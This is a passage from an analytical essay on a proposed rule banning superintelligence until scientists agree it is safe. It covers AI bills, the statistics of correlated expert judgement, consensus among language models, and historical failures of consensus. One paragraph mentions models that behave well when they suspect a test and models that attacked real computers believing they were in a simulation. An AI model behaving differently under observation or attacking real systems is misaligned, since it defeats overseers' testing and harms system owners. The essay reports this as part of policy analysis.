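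The SAFE AI Act draft contains a different kind of rule. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the draft with two other recent bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones. The regulator would judge each model separately, so it would not need a general finding that superintelligence was safe. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before release, so a model would stay off the market while the regulator was undecided, whereas it could be released if the regulator had only the power to block. This difference matters most when experts disagree, as they do about alignment.

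### The case for a consensus condition

Ordinary people can understand the Statement's condition without knowing what a training operation is. In FLI's poll, 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. A limit of 10²⁴ operations is more precise, but few voters could tell whether raising it to 10²⁵ would be reckless.

A company could not meet the condition alone. It can write its own safety case, choose the tests and train a model until it passes, but to create a consensus it would also have to convince academics, foreign scientists and its competitors' researchers. Some of them would improve their reputations by finding a flaw. They would need access to the model and its training records to look for flaws, so the condition would give companies a reason to share information they now keep private.

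The condition also leaves room for evidence that nobody has thought of yet. Legislators who listed the necessary tests in 2025 would probably have guarded against models that behave well because they suspect a test, but might have missed models that attack real computers because they believe they are in a simulation, as happened in 2026. Scientists could take such discoveries into account without waiting for legislators to amend the law. They could also accept a new type of proof, or a way of reading a model's motives, that no current law describes.

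Finally, the condition puts the burden of proof on the people who want to build superintelligence. If scientists disagree, the prohibition stays. Thiokol's engineers faced the opposite burden the night before the Challenger launch, when they were expected to prove that launching was unsafe.

### The case against

The condition may be impossible to meet, because the most direct evidence that people can control a superintelligence would come from building one, which the law would forbid. Under MIRI's treaty, alignment researchers could demonstrate success only on systems trained below the limit, and sceptics could reasonably say that this proved little about far more capable systems. Some of the Statement's signatories would welcome a permanent prohibition, but people who hope that superintelligence could cure diseases or reduce other dangers would see the condition as a permanent ban presented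 as temporary.

A prohibition that needs to last for decades might also end sooner. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Even with a global treaty, they accept that leaders might have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The leaders' decision would then depend on fear of a rival, whether or not scientists had reached a consensus.

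The condition could also be met too early. Making it law would increase that risk, because expert agreement would become weaker evidence of safety. At present, a researcher's opinion about alignment has little effect on what companies may build. If enough favourable opinions would legalise a product worth trillions of dollars, companies would have a strong reason to fund sympathetic research, hire likely critics and publicise encouraging results. Researchers who hoped to work on superintelligence would also have a reason to be persuaded that it could be built safely.

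Officials might also relax the condition as a planned date approached, as WHO's polio advisers did before the 2016 vaccine switch. "Broad scientific consensus" would be even easier to reinterpret than the polio condition, because the Statement sets no numerical threshold. Adding other conditions, as Scher and colleagues do, would give some protection. Even if experts agreed too soon, developers would still need a years-long record of solved alignment problems, which outsiders could check.

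## When agreement among experts is good evidence

A law that requires scientific consensus is based on the assumption that experts who agree are probably right. The oldest mathematical argument for this assumption is a theorem that the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem depends on the experts' errors being independent, which they rarely are.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

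Suppose that a group votes on a question with one right answer and one wrong one, that each member is right with the same probability, greater than one half, and that their errors are independent. By Condorcet's theorem, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time in a group of 11 and about 98 percent of the time in a group of 101.

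The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why real votes are seldom independent. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but their votes still have common causes, such as shared evidence and methods. A lying witness who fools one juror will probably fool the others too.

Suppose the available evidence supports the right answer on 95 percent of a field's questions and the wrong answer on the other 5 percent, and each expert follows the evidence 70 percent of the time. One expert is then right 68 percent of the time, and a majority of 1,000 experts is right about 95 percent of the time. Adding more experts cannot raise accuracy above 95 percent, because the majority of a larger group is even more likely to be wrong on the misleading questions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a general theorem of this kind, in which large groups do better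 than small ones but can still be wrong.

Even when experts' errors are independent, adding more experts helps only if they are competent enough. If an expert who is right 80 percent of the time takes a majority vote with two colleagues who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right only 74 percent of the time.

### How many independent experts a group is worth

Suppose that n experts each estimate a quantity, that their errors all have variance σ², and that the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For independent experts it would be σ² divided by their number, so the group is worth

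n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent experts. The table gives the result for several values of r.

| Correlation r | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A group of experts with correlation r is never worth more than 1/r independent experts, however large it is. At r = 0.2, 1,000 experts count for about five, and a million more would add almost nothing. Lowering the correlation helps much more, since 20 experts with r = 0.1 count for about seven.

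The formula is exact for averages but only approximate for votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested it on nine AI models that judged the same items. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, at which the formula makes nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. A separate method gave 2.16. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

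*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people who forecast events. At those levels, even a huge group would be worth only about three to ten independent forecasters. Correlations may be higher among specialists in a small field, who read the same papers and often trained together.

### Unanimity and dissent

Suppose ten reviewers each approve sound safety methods 80 percent of the time and unsound ones 20 percent of the time. If they judge independently and all approve a method, their agreement multiplies the odds that it is sound by 4¹⁰, or about a million.

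Now suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the reviewers share an error, or are under some pressure, that makes all ten approve whatever the method is like. The multiplier becomes

(0.95 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.2¹⁰ + 0.05) ≈ 3

After all ten reviewers approve the method, someone who began with even odds should give it a 75 percent chance of being sound. Under the same assumptions, one approval would justify 77 percent. Ten approvals are slightly weaker evidence than one because independent reviewers of this quality would all approve a sound method only about 11 percent of the time, so unanimity suggests that something other than independent judgment produced the agreement.

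If nine approve and one objects, the shared error cannot have occurred, and the multiplier rises to about 65,000. This exaggerates the value of one dissenter, because real shared errors usually leave a few people unconvinced. But it shows why Haddon-Cave wanted a "Mr Awkward" in the room, since one person's objection is a sign that the others could have objected too.

Unanimity is less suspicious when the question is easy. If each reviewer were right 99 percent of the time, the ten approvals would multiply the odds by about 18, and the chance that the method was sound would be 95 percent. Adding more reviewers could not raise that chance much further, because they might all still share the same error.

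### One question, 241 language models

AI systems are an extreme example of agreement that may not be independent. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) took the 2023 survey of AI researchers' general question about extinction or severe disempowerment and gave it to 241 models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10 percent. The middle 90 percent of the models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the researchers.

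The models' answers had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. If the answers were independent, unbiased estimates of the risk, their average would have a standard error of 0.3 points, about half that of the researchers' average. But nobody knows the true risk, so the small spread measures how closely the models agree, not how accurate they are.

Questions with known answers are a better guide to independence. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated quantities that researchers could check. The correlation between two models' errors averaged about 0.65 on measures that limit the effect of extreme items. With that correlation, 241 models would be equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. This is only a rough guide, because Kauk's study used mostly different models and a different kind of question. But even with a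 correlation of 0.2, the models in Kauk's study would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

Spiro found a still higher correlation, 0.77, among three older models that forecast 568 events. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because two forecasters who both give an event a 30 percent chance are both off by 70 points if it happens, even if they worked independently.

Shared errors also explain why a vote among models can fail. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option. Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more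 accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

Kauk thinks the models' answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by later training. Experts, researchers, surveys or the like came up in 18 percent of the models' explanations. Citing the models' 10 percent estimate to support the researchers' estimates may therefore count the same opinions twice. The models' agreement could contain some new information, since more expensive models gave higher estimates, but Kauk's data cannot show whether those models understood the risk better.

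Experts who consult the same few models could also become less independent of one another. Spiro looked for this among forecasters on the website Metaculus after ChatGPT launched and found no clear effect. The study was too small to detect a modest effect, and the forecasters, who were considerably more accurate than the models, had little reason to copy them.

### How agreement forms without new evidence

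In an information cascade, people follow earlier choices instead of their own evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) surveys the many models economists have built of this. In a simple model, people choose answer A or B one at a time. Each has a private clue that is right two times in three, and can see earlier choices but not the clues behind them. If the first two people choose A, the third should choose A even if their own clue favours B, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position, so 1,000 people can agree based on only two clues.

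The first two people are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. If they differ, their clues cancel and the process starts again. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer one time in five, even though everyone reasons correctly. If all 1,000 had written down their clues before seeing anyone's choice, the majority would almost never be wrong. Collecting opinions separately, as in the first round of a Delphi study, prevents such cascades, but it cannot remove errors people already had.

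Selection into a field can produce agreement before anyone does any research. If half of all students accept a field's central premise, and those who accept it are nine times as likely to join, the field starts with 90 percent agreement. A poll of its members would show a consensus that mostly reflects who joined.

Experts may also hide their disagreements. In 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences published a report on the biological effects of atomic radiation, in which leading geneticists presented a consensus despite major disagreements about safe doses. The philosopher John Beatty studied the group in *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006). According to Boaz Miller's summary in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Beatty found that the geneticists did this because they feared physicists would otherwise claim authority over radiation safety, and because they thought the public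 could not cope well with scientific uncertainty. A reader of the report could not have known that the panel was divided, just as the most senior Shuttle officials did not know that Thiokol's engineers had opposed the Challenger launch.

### Miller's conditions for shared knowledge

Miller, a philosopher at Zefat Academic College in Israel, proposes asking what best explains an agreement. The experts might have been lucky, like someone who reads the right time from a stopped watch. They might share a bias or have misleading evidence, or they might have agreed for political reasons. If these explanations are unlikely, the best remaining one is that the experts know the answer. Miller gives three conditions that make this more likely, each of which can hold to a greater or lesser degree:

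- **Social calibration.** The experts use the same standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their main terms. At a United Nations conference on population in 1994, delegates agreed on a text partly because terms such as "family planning" stayed open to different interpretations.
- **Apparent consilience of evidence.** Several different types of evidence seem to support the conclusion.
- **Social diversity.** People with different backgrounds, interests and employers accept it.

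The last condition does not follow from the other two. In *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, backed by studies of patients, animals and cells. The evidence would look varied, but if tobacco companies had paid for every study, the conclusion could easily be false.

Other philosophers weigh these conditions differently. Aviezer Tucker argues that uncoerced agreement in a large, varied group with no common bias is probably due to knowledge. Miriam Solomon argued earlier that people can accept the same theory for different bad reasons, such as pride, ideology or a preference for simple explanations, so agreement in a diverse group also needs varied evidence to support it. Jacob Stegenga thinks that better methods for assessing evidence could in principle make social diversity unnecessary. That may be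 true for people who can examine the evidence, but outsiders can often find out who paid for a study more easily than they can judge its methods.

The smallpox certification met all three conditions well, with a clear definition of success, several kinds of evidence and outside judges. SIKE's specialists were also well calibrated, since they agreed on the best known attack, but they were few, and much of their evidence concerned that attack.

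### Oreskes and Vickers on trusting consensus

In *Why Should We Trust Science?*, an extract from her book *Why Trust Science?*, Harvard historian of science Naomi Oreskes argues that we should trust scientists because they study the world directly and check one another's claims through peer review, conferences and later research. The checking matters because individual scientists can be biased or incompetent. Oreskes also wants extra scrutiny of work paid for by an interested party. According to a review published by Technology and Society, trust on her account is a matter of degree, and a consensus deserves less trust if the community behind it lacks diversity or does not give different views a fair hearing.

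Oreskes has also listed signs of a good theory, such as successful predictions and survival of attempts to refute it. Miller objects that these signs make the consensus redundant, because a theory with them would deserve trust even if most scientists rejected it. This is correct for someone who can check the signs, but most people cannot, so they use the consensus as a substitute for checking.

Vickers, who developed the quick poll of scientists, makes a bolder claim. Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, argues that no scientific claim has ever been overturned once it met two criteria:

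1. At least 95 percent of the relevant scientists would call it an established fact, without hedging.
2. The relevant community is large, international and diverse in its perspectives.

Vickers's best evidence comes from cases where scientists could later check a consensus by direct observation. In *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, he notes that geologists agreed that continents drift before instruments could measure the movement, and that microscopes later confirmed structures scientists had already agreed on, such as the double helix of DNA. Oreskes holds that scientific truths are "perishable". Vickers replies that nobody seriously expects to learn in 50 years that smoking does not cause cancer.

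The philosopher Mario Alai raises the most important objection in *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science?*, where he points out that Vickers relies on a record of past success without fully explaining it. If scientists can reach 95 percent agreement by following one another, or because nobody has yet thought of the right alternative, the next such consensus could fail. Vickers replies that scientists gain a reputation by finding errors, so serious doubts would usually leave more than 5 percent unconvinced. His reply assumes that people are trying to find errors.

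The record is also less conclusive than it sounds. Vickers lists 30 claims or bodies of knowledge that met his criteria long ago. If each counts as one independent trial, 30 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10 percent, by the same arithmetic as the Shuttle's 24 safe flights. Some entries cover many separate facts, so the limit may be lower. But Vickers chose the entries knowing how they had turned out, so the list may favor successes.

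Vickers does not define "diversity of perspectives" precisely either. He excludes nineteenth-century physics, a possible counterexample, partly because about 99 percent of its physicists were men. A lack of women may indicate a lack of perspectives, but if any community that was wrong can be excluded as not diverse enough, his claim becomes hard to test.

The first criterion is usefully demanding because experts can believe a claim without calling it an established fact. Nearly all the experts in Gasarch's 2019 poll believed that P and NP differ, yet complexity theorists would not call this established without a proof. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was also believed but not established, so its refutation is not a counterexample to Vickers.

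### Manufactured doubt and the cost of waiting

People can also err by rejecting a sound consensus. By the early 1950s, several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. In January 1954, American tobacco companies ran an advertisement in hundreds of newspapers, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in which they said there was no proof that cigarettes were a cause and promised to fund research. Ten years later, a committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The industry kept disputing the link, and an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo.

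Tobacco companies did not have to show that cigarettes were safe, because they could keep selling them as long as the question seemed open. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by Oreskes and the historian Erik Conway, describes how some scientists who had helped the tobacco industry later cast doubt on climate research. The Saturday Evening Post's *Why Do We Ignore the Dire Warnings of Scientists?* (2019) cites a 2004 analysis, led by Oreskes, of 928 papers on climate change, none of which disputed that humans were causing global warming. Many Americans were still unsure what scientists thought.

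Any story of expert error or failed consensus can also be misused to create doubt. For example, people who reject climate science often say that scientists in the 1970s predicted global cooling. According to IAFI's *How bad-faith arguments sow doubt by weaponizing scientific humility*, this was never the consensus, and most climate papers of that time pointed towards warming.

Dissent should face the same tests as agreement. Ten sceptical studies with the same funder may be little stronger as evidence than one, and dissenters who won't say what evidence would satisfy them give others no way to respond. Thiokol's engineers did say what would satisfy them before the Challenger disaster, when they named the lowest temperature at which they would accept a launch.

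Waiting for certainty can also harm people. Smokers who waited for proof that smoking was harmful kept smoking. The type 2 polio vaccine paralysed some people every year it was in use, so delaying its withdrawal until preparations were perfect would have done harm too.

### Inductive risk

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid weighing the consequences of error. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought scientists need much stronger evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

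Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists could state probabilities and let others decide what to do. Rudner had already answered that settling on a probability also means accepting a claim. Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 by showing that such choices come up throughout research. For example, pathologists who examined the livers of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, had to decide which borderline growths to count as cancer. Counting more of them raised the risk of a false alarm but lowered the risk of missing a danger.

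Jeffrey's advice is still useful where experts can follow it. If they only say that something is "safe", a reader cannot tell what risk they considered acceptable. A stated probability lets people with more to lose apply a stricter limit.

Suppose that an action fails with probability p. Success brings a gain G and failure a loss L, measured on the same scale. The expected result is positive if (1 − p)G is greater than pL, which means

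p / (1 − p) < G / L

so it is worth going ahead only if the odds of failure are below the ratio of gain to loss. On the Shuttle engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, a launch was worthwhile only if losing a crew was less than 99 times as bad as a successful flight was good. On the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, the loss could be nearly 100,000 times as bad.

The rule also limits what agreement alone can justify. If shared errors make a field's unanimous judgements wrong 5 percent of the time, the odds of failure are 1 to 19. A unanimous judgement that an action is safe cannot then justify taking it if failure would do more than 19 times as much harm as success would do good. Polling more experts who share those errors would not help, so further confidence has to come from direct evidence or from people who do not share them.

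The comparison changes if people can wait. Suppose that waiting reduces the eventual gain by C and brings a test that would detect a fatal flaw with probability d, in which case nobody goes ahead. Waiting is then better than acting now if

p / (1 − p) > C / (dL)

For example, let G be 100, L be 1,000 and p be 5 percent. The odds of failure are about 0.053, below the ratio G/L of 0.1, so acting now is better than never acting. But if a test would catch half of all flaws and the delay would reduce G by 10, it is better to wait for the test, because the odds are above the threshold of 10 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.02. Waiting raises the expected result from 45 to 60.5.

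| Situation | Loss L | Cost of delay C | Threshold for waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent failure, cheap delay | 1,000 | 10 | 0.02 | Wait |
| Repairable failure, cheap delay | 100 | 10 | 0.2 | Act now |
| Permanent failure, costly delay | 1,000 | 40 | 0.08 | Act now |

A repairable failure does less harm than an irreversible one, and people can learn from it before they try again. An irreversible failure also destroys the gains that later attempts would have made, so L should include them. Small risks add up. An action with a 1 percent chance of permanent failure each time has a 63 percent chance of causing at least one in 100 attempts, even though each attempt might look acceptable by itself.

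Waiting is not always the better choice when a decision is irreversible. As the last row of the table shows, the losses from delay can be too large, and if the test cannot detect the flaw, waiting brings losses and no information. Using the formula also requires a value for p, and in most of the historical cases the dispute was about that value.

### The cases compared

The cases are too few, and too heavily selected for failure, to test any theory of consensus. But they show that neither strict criteria nor several reviewers were enough on their own. NASA and the polio programme relaxed their own rules, and the Nimrod's reviewers did not examine the work. In the smallpox campaign, by contrast, officials kept to the rule they had set, and outsiders checked the evidence. The easiest errors to repair were mostly in mathematics and computer science, where people could correct a design or a paper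 before anyone was hurt.

| What people agreed on | Direct evidence | Independence of the judges | Criteria fixed beforehand | What revealed the error | Could people repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, 2003: the economy had become calmer, and for Lucas depression prevention was solved | Half a century without a depression | Low: they studied the same quiet period | None | The financial crisis of 2007–08 | Partly: a rescue prevented a depression |
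| Shuttle managers, 1986: Challenger could launch | 24 safe flights, several with damaged seals | Low: managers overruled the engineers | Yes, but NASA waived them | The loss of Challenger | The seal, but not the seven deaths |
| Nimrod reviewers, 2005: the fire risk was tolerable | 30 years of flying and an inaccurate safety case | Low: the adviser had not read the reports | Yes, but reviewers signed off with hazards still open | The loss of XV230 | Not the 14 deaths |
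| WHO, 1980: smallpox was gone | At least two years of active searching after the last known case | High: outside commissions checked each country | Yes, and WHO kept to them | No error found | An error would have been hard to repair |
| Polio advisers, 2015: countries could withdraw the type 2 vaccine | Wild type 2 virus gone, but surveillance was weak | Limited: the advisers had helped to plan the switch | Yes, but advisers relaxed a main one | Outbreaks that health workers could not stop | With difficulty: production had ended |
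| Protocol analysts, 1989: Needham-Schroeder was correct | A proof that assumed honest users | Low: a designer helped to write the logic | Formal rules, with the wrong kind of attacker | Lowe's attack in 1995 | Yes: Lowe added a name to one message |
| SIKE specialists, 2021: the best known attack was far too slow | Ten years of failed attacks | Limited: few people had the skills | Yes: NIST's public competition | A new attack in 2022 | The scheme was lost, but NIST had not adopted it |
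| Authors and reviewers, 2018: new image defences worked | The authors' own tests | Low: the tests shared a weakness | Standard tests that were too weak | Independent re-tests | Yes, before wide use |
| Complexity theorists, to 2026: the Exponential Time Hypothesis was probably true | Decades of failed searches, but no proof | Low: similar training and methods | Yes: only a proof would settle it | A machine-checked refutation by AI | Mostly: papers had stated the assumption |
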